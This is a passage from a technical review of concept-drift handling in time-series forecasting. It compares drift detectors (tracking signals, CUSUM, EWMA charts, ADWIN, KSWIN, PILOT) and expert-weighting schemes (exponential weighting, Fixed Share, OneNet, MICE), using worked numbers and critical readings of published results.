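No fixed size was best everywhere. For a small neural network with one of the detectors, 128 observations gave an MSE of 9.9 on the motion data and 512 gave 23.9. On the chemical plant data, 512 was better, at 1.80 against 2.04. CALIPER scored 7.1 on the motion data and 1.79 on the chemical plant data.

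By the average MSEs in Fujiwara and colleagues' full tables, CALIPER matched or beat the best fixed size in 16 of 32 combinations of dataset, model and detector, so their conclusion that it does so consistently is too strong. Their point that nobody knows the best fixed size in advance is more convincing, and when CALIPER did worse than that size, the gap was usually small.

CALIPER had a lower average MSE than incremental updating in 24 of the 32 combinations. Some of the differences were very large. The small neural network reached an MSE of 412.6 on the motion data when it learned incrementally, evidently because its updates had become unstable. But incremental updating had the lower MSE on the chemical plant data with two of the four models (1.53 against 1.82 in one case) and on the car data with a Transformer (1.87 against 2.07). DynaME's generalist also learns incrementally, so during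 a long alarm the system might do better to retrain it once enough new data have arrived, though small updates are sometimes the better choice.

CALIPER could also control when weight returns to the specialists, keeping it on the generalist until the new data pass the test. The test uses only the next observation, so it doesn't have to wait 24 hours for a complete forecast to be scored. Nobody has tried this, and a pass would not mean that every specialist is ready. The data might pass after four days, when a weekly specialist still has no new samples. A pass would be better evidence that the generalist can learn the new regime than that the specialists have already learned it.

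The test has some theoretical support, but not enough to close this gap. Fujiwara and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the series evolves, that similar situations are more strongly linked to similar next values in data that clearly pass the test than in data that clearly fail it. They offer only an informal argument that this stronger link makes retraining more reliable. If the new regime is mostly noise, similar situations may never predict similar outcomes and the data may never pass, so a system that waited for a pass would also need a time limit.

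## Other ways to detect that a forecaster has started to fail

CALIPER relies on a separate method to detect drift, and DynaME's danger signal is only one option. Forecasters have monitored their errors automatically since the 1960s, and some of the early signals avoid weaknesses in DynaME's. Newer methods estimate whether errors will grow, or check for changes in the inputs before any outcomes arrive.

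### Tracking signals

Exponential smoothing moves the old forecast a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new observation. Trigg's tracking signal, from 1964, checks whether such forecasts are consistently too high or too low. It uses two running averages of the forecast error e, one with the sign and one without:

Eₜ = αeₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

MADₜ = α|eₜ| + (1 − α)MADₜ₋₁

Tₜ = |Eₜ / MADₜ|.

If the forecasts are too high about as often as too low, the errors cancel in E, and T stays near 0. If they are all too low, T approaches 1. Baylor University's *Chapter 10* sets the alarm level at 0.5 for α = 0.1 and 0.74 for α = 0.2.

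Because T is a ratio, it has the same value in megawatts as in standardised units, and a lasting rise in noise, which raises both averages, leaves it roughly unchanged. DynaME's signal has neither property. But T stays small when positive and negative errors cancel. When the factory in the earlier example moves from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, the MSE of a forecast copied from eight hours ago rises from 0 to 3, but with α = 0.1, T settles below about 0.3, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

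A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up all the errors instead of smoothing them and divides the total by MAD. *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) compares it with Trigg's signal on 1,000 simulated series whose level jumps at period 21. Gardner set each alarm level to give an average of one false alarm per 100 periods. Both signals used α = 0.1. The table shows how many periods each took to detect the jump with a slow and a fast forecaster.

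| Jump (standard deviations) | CUSUM, forecaster α = 0.1 | Trigg, forecaster α = 0.1 | CUSUM, forecaster α = 0.3 | Trigg, forecaster α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Trigg's signal does badly on small jumps because it often falls back before it reaches the alarm level. As the forecaster moves towards the new level, the errors shrink and the early ones lose weight in E. This problem is worse when the forecaster adapts faster. DynaME has a similar problem, since its model also learns during the alarm and its running average catches up. The cumulative sum doesn't discount old errors, but for the same reason it probably needs more manual resets after outliers.

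Three years later, *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) used new performance measures and reached the opposite conclusion, finding Trigg's signal substantially better than the cumulative sum. It also warned that published alarm levels can produce false-alarm rates quite different from the stated ones.

Trigg and Leach used the signal to control the forecaster by replacing the fixed α with Tₜ, so that a biased forecaster adapts faster. This rule reacts much faster to a real jump, but it can be unstable. Suppose the town's forecasts normally miss by 10 megawatts in either direction, and one faulty reading is 100 megawatts too high. If the averages in the signal use 0.1, T jumps from 0 to 0.53 and the next forecast rises by 53 megawatts. A fixed α of 0.1 would have raised it by 10. The errors that follow have the opposite sign, so they offset the outlier's effect on E, which lowers T and slows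 the recovery. After two normal readings, T is 0.04 and the forecast is still 42 megawatts too high, compared with 8 for the fixed α.

As of 1985, there was no credible evidence for any of the many schemes of this kind, according to Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*. He names one later exception, by Taylor, which sets

αₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(a + bVₜ)),

where V can be the latest squared error. On 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition, it had the lowest mean percentage error of all the methods Taylor tested. The constants a and b come from fitting the method to each series. If b is negative, a large error speeds up the smoothing, and if b is positive, it slows the smoothing down, which suits a series with many outliers. DynaME's signal is also an exponential function of a squared quantity, but its constants are the same for every dataset and a larger deviation always means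 more alarm.

### Limits scaled to normal variation

An EWMA control chart compares a running average of recent values with their normal level and spread. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, applied it to classifiers, with X = 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The chart computes

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

and raises an alarm when Zₜ > μ₀ + Lσ_Z. Here μ₀ is the normal mean of X, and σ_Z is the normal standard deviation of Z, which settles at σ_X√(λ/(2 − λ)). Ross and colleagues use λ = 0.2.

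The same chart could monitor a forecaster's MSE. If the MSE on the traffic data averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit with L = 3 is 0.5. If the MSE then triples to 1.2, Z reaches 0.56 at the first step and the alarm goes off. DynaME's signal would be 0.006. On a dataset with an average MSE of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the limit would be 6, and a tripling would set off the alarm at the second step.

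The two methods also use the moving average differently. DynaME compares the latest score with it as the baseline, so the method detects only sudden jumps. The chart uses it as the recent value and compares it with a baseline that is fixed or changes more slowly, so a moderate but lasting rise can build up in the average until it crosses the limit. When the normal level is unknown, Ross and colleagues estimate it as the plain average of all values so far. This estimate also adjusts to a lasting change, but more and more slowly as the record grows.

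L sets the false-alarm rate, usually given as the average number of observations between false alarms. Ross and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. All five could be false if the detector averages one false alarm every 100 observations, but most are probably real if it averages one every 5,000. They simulate the chart in advance to find the L that gives the chosen rate at each normal error level. For a 24-hour forecast scored every hour, one false alarm per 1,000 scores would mean about one every six weeks.

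The formula for σ_Z assumes independent values, but successive 24-hour scores share 23 of their 24 outcomes. If the hourly squared errors are independent, the true standard deviation of Z is about 0.90σ_X, not the 0.33σ_X that the formula gives. A limit set at three of the formula's standard deviations is then only about 1.1 true standard deviations from the mean, and ordinary variation would cross it often. Operators would have to set the limit by running the chart on real scores from a stable period.

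*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) does estimate the normal spread from a stable baseline, but still uses the formula to calculate the limit from that spread. It mentions 200 to 370 observations between false alarms as typical targets. It also treats only increases in error as a sign of harmful drift, which avoids DynaME's false alarm when errors fall.

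### ADWIN, Page-Hinkley and KSWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and reports a change. For values between 0 and 1, the simplest form of the threshold is √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n is the length of the window, n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. If the underlying mean is constant, the chance of a false alarm at any step is at most δ. The window grows in stable periods and shrinks after a change, so its mean approximates the ideal forecaster in the earlier example, which discarded all values from before the jump.

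The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each value exceeds the running mean plus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when this sum rises above its lowest point by more than a set threshold. By default it detects only increases in the mean, as *LE3D* (2022) notes. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but later detection. The user must set both the allowance and the threshold in units of the error, so values that suit the electricity data could be useless on the traffic data. DynaME's coefficient of 0.01 has the same drawback.

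KSWIN compares whole distributions instead of means. It takes the latest r values and r values picked at random from the older part of its window, then finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (*From XAI to MLOps*, 2024). It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a critical value, which depends on r and a significance level α. With r = 30 and α = 0.01, the critical value is about 0.4. KSWIN can detect a change in spread even when the mean stays the same, but it also reacts to improvements. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), which introduced KSWIN, warns that it can miss a recurring change if the samples always fall on the same phase of the cycle.

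Tests of these detectors on forecast errors have given conflicting results. Miao and colleagues compared their own threshold rule with three detectors on 301-step streams of cloud workload data with artificial drift. ADWIN never raised an alarm, and neither did DDM, which was designed for classification errors. Page-Hinkley raised between zero and five alarms. Miao and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for classification errors don't suit continuous forecast errors.

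The formula above explains why ADWIN detected no drift on one of the two datasets Miao and colleagues used. They rescaled the errors so that the normal level was 0.5, and the drift raised errors by only about 5%, or 0.025 on that scale. With 150 values on each side of the change and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.26. On the other dataset, an abrupt change made the frozen model's errors roughly seven times as large. By the same formula, ADWIN should have detected that change within about 30 steps, so its failure to do so may be due to how they ran the test.

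The Page-Hinkley test raised few alarms there, and the updates they triggered had mixed effects. After the abrupt change, five updates cut the mean absolute error from 0.1289 to 0.0722, but the threshold rule reached 0.0261. Under gradual drift, two updates raised the error from 0.0329 to 0.0442.

### Learning when to retrain

A detector that reports a change in past errors can't say whether errors will keep growing. PILOT, the system by Kwak and colleagues, learns to predict this from a forecaster's own record. It works in four steps:

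- **Describe the errors.** Once all the outcomes of a forecast are in, PILOT computes five numbers: the mean signed error, the mean absolute error, the MSE, and 20-step averages of the last two (with a square root for the MSE). It standardises each with data from a separate training period.
- **Build a label.** In that training period, with the forecaster frozen, the label at each step is the average MSE over the next 48 hours minus the average over the previous 48. This needs no test of what retraining would have achieved.
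- **Train a scorer.** The scorer reads the last 24 sets of five numbers, summarised by their averages, their maxima and their latest values. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units turns these 15 inputs into a prediction of the label.
- **Trigger.** In operation, PILOT retrains the forecaster on the latest 1,000 steps when the score is more than one standard deviation above its running mean. It then waits at least 100 hours before it can retrain again, a pause called the cooldown.

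Kwak and colleagues tested PILOT on eight datasets with the forecasting models iTransformer, TimesNet and DLinear, which is linear. The lookback window and the horizon were both 96 steps. They compared PILOT with never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and four other methods. These were CARA, which weighs the cost of an outdated model against the cost of retraining; UPF, which predicts future performance; and ADWIN and KSWIN, which monitored the MSE.

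The table gives the average MSE over the eight datasets, calculated from the published results, with the average rank among the seven policies in brackets.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.2954 (6.33) | 0.2863 (4.35) | 0.3602 (6.17) |
| Fixed intervals | 0.2862 (2.73) | 0.2748 (3.29) | 0.3148 (3.00) |
| ADWIN | 0.2876 (4.13) | 0.2737 (3.21) | 0.3159 (3.71) |
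| KSWIN | 0.2864 (3.81) | 0.2805 (5.13) | 0.3198 (3.58) |
| CARA | 0.2914 (4.85) | 0.2788 (4.73) | 0.3237 (4.90) |
| UPF | 0.2882 (4.15) | 0.2774 (4.92) | 0.3172 (3.73) |
| PILOT | 0.2857 (2.00) | 0.2708 (2.38) | 0.3157 (2.92) |

PILOT has the best average rank with all three models and is significantly better in 14 of 18 comparisons. The four exceptions all involve TimesNet. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence a little, because each treats three runs on the same dataset as independent results.

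PILOT's accuracy gains are often small. With DLinear on ETTh1, a dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, it lowers the MSE from 0.4572 without retraining to 0.4501, a 1.6% reduction. PILOT's average MSE is 0.2% lower than that of retraining at fixed intervals with DLinear, 1.4% lower with iTransformer and 0.3% higher with TimesNet. An operator who already retrains on a schedule would gain little accuracy from PILOT, though PILOT often retrains less frequently.

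KSWIN, CARA and UPF all ranked below no retraining with iTransformer. KSWIN retrained almost every time the cooldown allowed, such as about 50 times out of a possible 52 or so on the electricity data. One likely reason is that, with a horizon of 96, the latest few scores share most of their outcomes, so even without drift they resemble one another more than they resemble a random sample of older scores. KSWIN did worse than no retraining on four of the eight datasets, but it gained so much on ETTm1 that its average MSE was still lower than with no retraining.

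Good detection doesn't help if the response is harmful. With iTransformer on exchange rates, PILOT had the highest error of all the policies, 0.1125 against 0.0939 without retraining. Among the policies that retrained at least twice, error rose steadily with the number of retrainings, from 0.0923 for ADWIN, which retrained twice, to 0.1125 for PILOT, which retrained 21 times. DynaME responds to an alarm more mildly, by moving weight to an existing generalist. PILOT's score might therefore work well as a replacement for the danger signal, but nobody has tried it.

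Kwak and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the updates matters. Using DLinear, they compared PILOT with the same number of retrainings spread evenly over the stream, and PILOT was better on seven of eight datasets. But the ETTh1 result is hard to believe. About 17 evenly spaced retrainings gave an MSE of 0.5619, while the fixed-interval policy in the main comparison retrained 16 times and scored 0.4514. Such a small difference in schedule should not matter that much, so the two tests probably differ in some other way.

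A more direct check is the share of triggers that came while errors were growing, which was 71% for PILOT, 48% for fixed intervals and 51% for KSWIN. PILOT caught only 47% of the episodes of growing error, while KSWIN caught 57% but with more needless retraining.

### Signals that need no outcomes

Every method so far has to wait for outcomes when it monitors forecast errors. PROCEED, the method by Zhao and Shen, avoids part of this wait by comparing inputs. As Li and colleagues describe it, PROCEED turns the current lookback window into one vector and the latest fully scored example into another. The difference between the two vectors represents the drift since that example. A second network converts this difference into adjustments to the forecasting model's parameters, and the adjusted model makes the forecast straight away. PROCEED has no threshold or alarm, and therefore no false-alarm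 rate, and a small difference can lead to a small adjustment.

Li and colleagues argue that summarising each input before comparing them can hide changes. Their own method, Unmix Drift, first describes both inputs as mixtures of the same learned components and compares them component by component:

d = w₁(m₁ − r₁) + … + w_K(m_K − r_K),

where m is a component's share in the current window, r is its share in the latest scored example and w is its weight. The components don't necessarily correspond to anything recognisable, such as a daily cycle. In the full method, each share is a list of numbers, and d is a vector.

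Unmix Drift needs unequal weights because the shares add to one in both mixtures, so their differences add to zero and equal weights would always give d = 0. It gives more weight to the component whose response, measured before the shares are computed, has changed more in relative terms. For example, if the shares of two components move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give d = 0.04. If both responses change by the same proportion, the weights are equal and d is zero, so with two components the method can miss a real change in the mixture.

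A generator network turns d into scaling factors for selected layers of the model. These factors apply only to the current forecast, so a wrong adjustment does not carry over directly into the next one. The underlying model continues to learn from completed examples.

A signal that arrives early can still be weak. In Unmix Drift, the latest scored example includes its outcomes, so with L = 96 and H = 24 it covers the last 120 hours, and the current window is the last 96 of those. Suppose a system compared only the means of these two periods. Twelve hours after demand jumps by three standard deviations, the mean of the current window has risen by 0.375 standard deviations and that of the longer period by 0.30, a difference of just 0.075. The difference peaks at 0.6 after four days. The trained networks can respond to much more than the mean, so they may react sooner, but the two periods they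 compare share most of their data.

Input signals can also react to harmless changes. In a heatwave that causes only virtual drift (a change in the inputs alone), a detector on the inputs would raise an alarm, although the forecasts may still be good. *From XAI to MLOps* points out that using KSWIN on inputs assumes that any change in the inputs also changes their relation to the outcomes, which is false in this case. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* lists more false alarms as a general drawback of detectors that monitor the data instead of the errors.

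PROCEED and Unmix Drift can reduce this problem by learning from training data which differences require an adjustment. This works when the drift resembles earlier drift. After an emergent drift, the generator converts an unfamiliar difference into parameter changes that may not help.

The opposite problem arises when many households start charging cars at night. The evening before the change looks like any other, so comparing inputs can't warn of it. But the first night's demand enters the lookback window within hours, well before the 24-hour forecasts that used it can be fully scored. In forecasting, an input signal therefore usually does detect real drift, but only after the drift has begun.

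Input signals are more useful when outcomes take longer to arrive. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) forecasts the quality of sintered iron ore, which a laboratory measures only after production. Its system compares the distributions of recent and older process data and, if they differ enough, fine-tunes the model before it forecasts. When the laboratory results arrive, the system uses the actual errors to correct any remaining bias. DynaME could similarly use both signals, shifting a little weight to the generalist as soon as the inputs change and the rest when errors rise.

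## Weighting experts by their past losses

DynaME computes its danger signal from the error of the combined forecast, so the signal can't show which expert failed. Suppose an unstable update leaves the generalist's forecasts 15 standard deviations too high while the specialists are exactly right. The generalist's weight in calm periods is 0.28, so the combined forecast misses by 4.2 standard deviations, and the MSE jumps from 1 to 17.6. The danger signal rises to 0.92, and the blending formula raises the generalist's weight to 0.94. The next forecast misses by 14.1 standard deviations. The fallback has made the squared error eleven times larger, at 199, which keeps the danger signal high.

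This could happen in practice, since incremental updates evidently became unstable in one of the CALIPER experiments. The obvious remedy is to score each expert separately and favour those with low losses. DynaME could do this with the individual forecasts it already computes.

### Exponential weighting and regret

The standard rule multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss ℓ, then rescales the weights so that they add to one:

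wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ) / [w₁ exp(−ηℓ₁) + … + w_n exp(−ηℓ_n)].

The learning rate η sets how strongly losses affect the weights. If the weights start equal, they depend only on each expert's total loss so far. With η = 1, an expert whose total loss is 2 higher than another's has e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the other's weight.

Theorists judge such rules by their regret, which is the total loss of the combined forecast minus the total loss of a comparison chosen with hindsight, most simply the best single expert. Results in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) imply that, for squared errors with η = 1/2 and all forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, the regret against the best of n experts is at most 2 ln n. With four experts, this bound is about 2.8, regardless of the data or the length of the stream.

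To prove the bound, let W be the sum of exp(−η × total loss) over all n experts, so W starts at n. At this learning rate, the combined forecast's loss in each round is at most the fall in ln W divided by η. Its total loss is therefore at most (ln n − ln W) / η, where W is now the final value. If the best expert's total loss is L*, W is at least exp(−ηL*), so the combined forecast's total loss is at most L* + (ln n) / η.

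Standardised data don't stay between 0 and 1. If all values lie between −5 and 5, squared errors can be 100 times as large, so the bound rises to 277 and the learning rate has to fall to 0.005. Over a year of hourly forecasts, a bound of 277 averages only 0.03 per hour. But at this learning rate, an expert whose MSE is higher by 2 loses just 1% of its relative weight each hour.

The bound of √(2T ln n) over T rounds holds only against the best single expert. Zhang and colleagues state it against the best fixed combination of experts, a stronger claim that is false. Suppose one expert always forecasts 1 too high and another always 2 too low. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give a perfect forecast, but exponential weighting scores each expert separately and moves nearly all the weight to the first, so the combined forecast stays almost 1 too high. A rule of this kind would also have discarded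 the inaccurate but useful Saturday model during the French lockdown.

The proof's second weakness here is that it assumes drift is gradual enough for losses not to jump, so it does not cover regime changes.

### The slow switch

Forecasts can be very poor even when the guarantee holds. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts over 100 rounds. Expert A has a loss of 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the last 50, and expert B has the reverse.

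With η = 1, A holds nearly all the weight within a few rounds. At the switch, B's weight is about e⁻⁵⁰ times A's. Each round after the switch multiplies that ratio by e, so the weights take another 50 rounds to become equal. The delay always matches the length of the old regime, so if A had been the better expert for four months, B would take four months to catch up.

If the combined loss is the weighted average of the two experts' losses, the rule loses about 50.5 over the 100 rounds. Either expert alone would have lost 50, so the regret is only about 0.5. By this measure the rule did very well, though it relied on the wrong expert for nearly half the stream. A better comparison is the best *sequence* of experts, A and then B, which loses nothing.

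A lower learning rate doesn't solve the problem. With η = 0.01, A's weight rises only to 0.62 by round 50 and is back at 0.5 by round 100, so the rule barely distinguishes the experts in either half.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solve this by never letting an expert's weight get too small. After the exponential update, every expert gives away a fraction α of its weight, which the others share equally. If v is an expert's weight after the exponential update, its new weight is

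w = (1 − α)v + α(1 − v) / (n − 1).

This is the original rule as *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) presents it. With two experts and α = 0.01, B can't fall below 0.01, and in the example it settles at 0.016 while A is better. From there it recovers quickly:

| Rounds since the switch | B's weight, exponential, η = 1 | B's weight, exponential, η = 0.01 | B's weight, Fixed Share, η = 1 |
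|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | almost 0 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| **Total loss, all 100 rounds** | 50.5 | 50.1 | 6.8 |

Fixed Share needs four rounds where plain exponential weighting needs 50, and it would still need four after a regime of any length. The drawback is that it puts 0.016 of the weight on the worse expert in every calm round. A common variant, which *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) analyses, instead mixes in equal weights for all the experts and takes five rounds at the same α.

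DynaME's minimum weight b looks similar but protects only the generalist, so the gate can still push a specialist's weight almost to zero.

Fixed Share has a bound against the best sequence of experts with k switches in T rounds. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give it as

regret ≤ c [(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k],

where c depends on the loss function and is 2 for the squared errors above. The first term is the cost of not knowing which expert is best in each section, and the second is mostly the cost of not knowing when the switches occur. For four experts and 12 switches in a year of hourly rounds, the bound is 218, of which the second term makes up 158.

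On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.025 per hour. For data between −5 and 5, it becomes 2.5 per hour, a weak guarantee given that DynaME's average MSE on the electricity benchmark is 4.07. The bound also assumes an α matched to the number of switches, which nobody knows in advance. An α of 0.01 suits about one switch every 100 rounds.

*Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies Fixed Share to experts that differ in window size, with a charge for every change in the weights. In a single step, the absolute changes in all the weights add up to at most η times the spread between the highest and lowest loss, plus 2α(1 − 1/n). With four experts, losses between 0 and 1, η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this limit is 0.115. DynaME's fallback from 0.28 to 0.98 changes the weights by a total of 1.4 in one step. Fixed Share with these settings prevents such abrupt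 shifts, which also means it can't drop a failing expert at once.

### Experts that become useful again

Under Fixed Share, an expert that was excellent last month but has done badly since has about the same minimum weight as one that was never good. Bousquet and Warmuth distinguish the two by storing the weights from earlier rounds. The new weights are 1 − α times the current ones plus α times a mixture of all the past ones, so an expert that used to have a large weight receives a larger share of the α. The simplest version counts all past rounds equally and needs to store only the average of their weights. Another version gives the weights from d rounds ago a share proportional to 1/d, which has a better bound but takes more memory.

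Suppose there are 100 experts, α is 0.01, and one expert held nearly all the weight for half the stream before another replaced it. Fixed Share gives the old leader about 0.0001 of the weight per round, while mixing in the average of past weights gives it 0.005, or 50 times as much. With η = 1 and a loss gap of 1, the old leader then returns about four rounds sooner.

With four experts, however, the two shares are 0.0033 and 0.005, and the old leader returns less than half a round sooner. DynaME has at most five experts, so it would gain almost nothing. A system like MOOE, with 25 experts, would gain two or three rounds.

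Fixed Share's bound includes a term for picking from all n experts at every switch. Bousquet and Warmuth's bound replaces this with a term for finding a small pool of experts once and another for picking from the pool at each switch, but it counts the timing of the switches twice. For the year with 12 switches, if the best expert alternates between two of the four, their bound is about 400, compared with 218 for Fixed Share. It becomes the smaller of the two only with many thousands of experts. Robinson and Herbster later found a method that avoids part of the double counting. Under mild conditions on the number of experts, its bound is below Fixed Share's whenever the pool is no larger than the number of switches.

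Any rule that uses past losses is hard to apply to DynaME's specialists. A specialist's period can change from one step to the next, so its past losses may effectively belong to a different expert. The system would have to record losses by period instead of by specialist.

### What feedback delay does to the guarantees

All these bounds assume that each round's losses arrive before the next forecast. With a 24-hour horizon, the losses arrive a day late and combine old and new outcomes.

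Suppose again that A's hourly loss goes from 0 to 1 and B's from 1 to 0, but each score is now the average loss over a 24-hour forecast. One hour after the switch, A's score is 1/24 and B's is 23/24, so the rule still moves weight towards A. B's score drops below A's only after 12 hours. With the same settings as before, Fixed Share takes 20 hours instead of four to give B more than half the weight.

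A simple way to keep a guarantee is to run 24 copies of the rule, one for each hour of the day. The noon copy learns only from noon forecasts, so yesterday's full score is available when it next runs. Each copy satisfies the original bound, but the overall bound is the sum of all 24. For exponential weighting with four experts, this raises the limit from 2.8 to 67, which is still small over a year.

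Using separate copies raises the total bound for Fixed Share from 218 to about 3,400, because each copy has only 365 rounds in which to follow the same 12 switches. That is 0.39 per hour, a large amount when the largest possible loss is 1. Other schemes may do better than separate copies, but none can use outcomes that haven't happened yet.

The delay matters most for short, familiar changes. At noon on Saturday, the latest forecast that can be scored was issued at noon on Friday, and half of its outcomes are from Friday. Weights based on past losses would reach their weekend values at about the time the weekend ends, and would then keep those values into Monday. DynaME's gate takes the current window as input, so it can learn to recognise a Friday evening and shift weight in advance. Past losses are better suited to lasting changes that the gate has not been trained on, and a system could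 reasonably use both.

### OneNet's short-term correction

One of OneNet's two forecasters treats each series separately, and the other uses the relations between series. Zhang and colleagues train each forecaster on its own error, so a low weight doesn't slow its learning. They also keep separate weights for every series. If one of the 321 electricity clients changes, OneNet can reweight the forecasters for that client alone. DynaME can't do this with its single danger signal.

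Their first idea for the slow switch was to reset the weights to equal values every K steps. This gives a better bound over short stretches but a worse one over the whole stream, because each reset discards everything the rule has learned. OneNet instead keeps the long-term weights w from exponential weighting and adds a short-term correction b:

w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ + bᵢ) / Σ(w + b).

A small two-layer network produces b. Its inputs are the latest scored forecasts, each multiplied by its long-term weight, and the actual outcome. If the long-term weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the network outputs −0.5 and 0.5, the final weights are 0.49 and 0.51, so a single step can offset a preference built up over many steps. Zhang and colleagues train the network directly to reduce the error of the combined forecast, much as one would train an ordinary gate, although they describe this part as reinforcement learning.

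The experiments compared several ways of combining the same two forecasters on four datasets, at horizons of 1, 24 and 48. The table gives the average MSE over all 12 settings and the results at a horizon of 1 on two of the datasets.

| Method | Average, all settings | ETTh2, horizon 1 | Electricity, horizon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone (FSNet) | 1.594 | 0.466 | 3.143 |
| Gate that reads the input window | 1.005 | 0.488 | 3.312 |
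| Simple average | 0.918 | 0.381 | 2.458 |
| Gate that reads the two forecasts | 0.820 | 0.476 | 2.474 |
| Exponential weighting only | 0.797 | 0.383 | 2.546 |
| Short-term weights only | 0.778 | 0.374 | 2.457 |
| OneNet (both) | 0.747 | 0.380 | 2.351 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second forecaster. Adding the correction to exponential weighting lowers the average MSE by another 6%, but the results at horizons of 24 and 48 involve information leakage, and all the errors rise steeply when feedback is delayed. At a horizon of 1, where no leakage can occur, the correction reduces the error by 8% on the electricity data and makes almost no difference on the other three datasets.

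The long-term weights may matter less than the design suggests. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for these weights, and the MSE changed by no more than about 2% on any dataset. At the lowest rate, the weights would often stay close to equal, so they may serve mainly as a steady starting point for the correction.

The comparison also leaves out Fixed Share, which addresses the slow switch between experts with one extra parameter and no network to train. Without it, we can't tell whether the learned correction helps enough to justify training a network.

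OneNet's poor result for a gate that reads the input window is relevant to DynaME, whose gate also uses the input. But in tests by Hong and colleagues, even a simplified gate that reads the raw window beat a simple average on all five datasets. The evidence conflicts, perhaps because OneNet's version of this gate is a single linear layer. Neither test supports ignoring past losses altogether.

### MICE: a fast level and a slow level

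Wu and colleagues use past losses twice in MICE, their system for classifying data streams with recurring patterns. A pretrained network that never changes reads each new case along with a stored set of labelled examples, and each set acts as an expert. Some sets hold examples of an old pattern, and others hold only recent data. The default is the set of the latest 1,000 examples.

The fast level gives each expert a weight proportional to exp(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the expert's average loss on the latest batch of 100 labelled cases. Older losses don't count, so an expert can gain most of the weight after one good batch. With five experts, one whose average loss is at least 0.3 lower than each of the others' gets at least 83% of the weight in the next batch.

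The weakness of this rule is that a single batch is noisy. On real data streams, the typical gap between the best two experts was only about 0.01, which could easily be chance. The slow level therefore decides how far to trust the fast level. It has just two candidates, the fast level's combined prediction and the default, and it keeps a discounted total of each one's losses:

Lₜ = 0.9 Lₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ.

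It then weights the two by exp(−0.45L). The loss is half the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual class), so the loss lies between 0 and 1.

The discounting also prevents the slow switch. Because each loss is at most 1, L can't exceed 10, and neither candidate's weight can fall below 0.011. In the example with experts A and B, the totals would become equal within seven batches, no matter how long the old regime had lasted.

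### What the bound promises

Wu and colleagues prove that the discounted regret of MICE against the default never exceeds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for any sequence of data, even one chosen to do the most harm. This regret is the sum of the amounts by which MICE's loss exceeded the default's in each batch, with each amount multiplied by 0.9 for every batch that has passed since. An ordinary regret bound limits only the total excess loss, so in principle all of it could occur at once after years of good results. The discounted bound limits recent excess losses, which are the ones a user notices.

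But 1.39 is a loose limit. The discount factors add up to 10, so MICE's average loss over recent batches can exceed the default's by up to 0.139. The default's average loss on the real streams was 0.116, so MICE could do more than twice as badly and still satisfy the bound. The bound also permits one completely wrong batch, which adds at most 1 to the excess loss, but not two in a row unless MICE had beaten the default shortly before.

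The bound does not guarantee that MICE will be accurate. If the default fails after a regime change, MICE can fail equally badly without violating the bound. The bound covers probability scores, so it does not limit how many more cases MICE will misclassify than the default.

The results were much better than the guarantee, with a largest discounted regret of 0.15 over 33 development streams. On 29 real streams, the fast level alone was up to 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the default, and adding the slow level cut the largest shortfall to 0.25 points. On artificial streams with clearly recurring patterns, the slow level lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.8% to 86.4%.

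These results don't depend on the guarantee. The proof no longer applies when the slow level's learning rate is 10 instead of 1/2, and in an adversarial test the discounted regret reached 4.4. Yet on the real streams, that version had the same average accuracy, and its largest shortfall was even smaller, at 0.08 points.

The choice of loss mattered far more. When Wu and colleagues replaced the half Brier score with the log-loss, which has no upper limit, accuracy on one artificial stream fell from 86.4% to 74.9%. With the log-loss, one batch of confident but wrong predictions outweighed the next ten batches. The MSE has no upper limit either, so a single faulty meter reading could have the same effect in a forecasting version unless its losses were capped.

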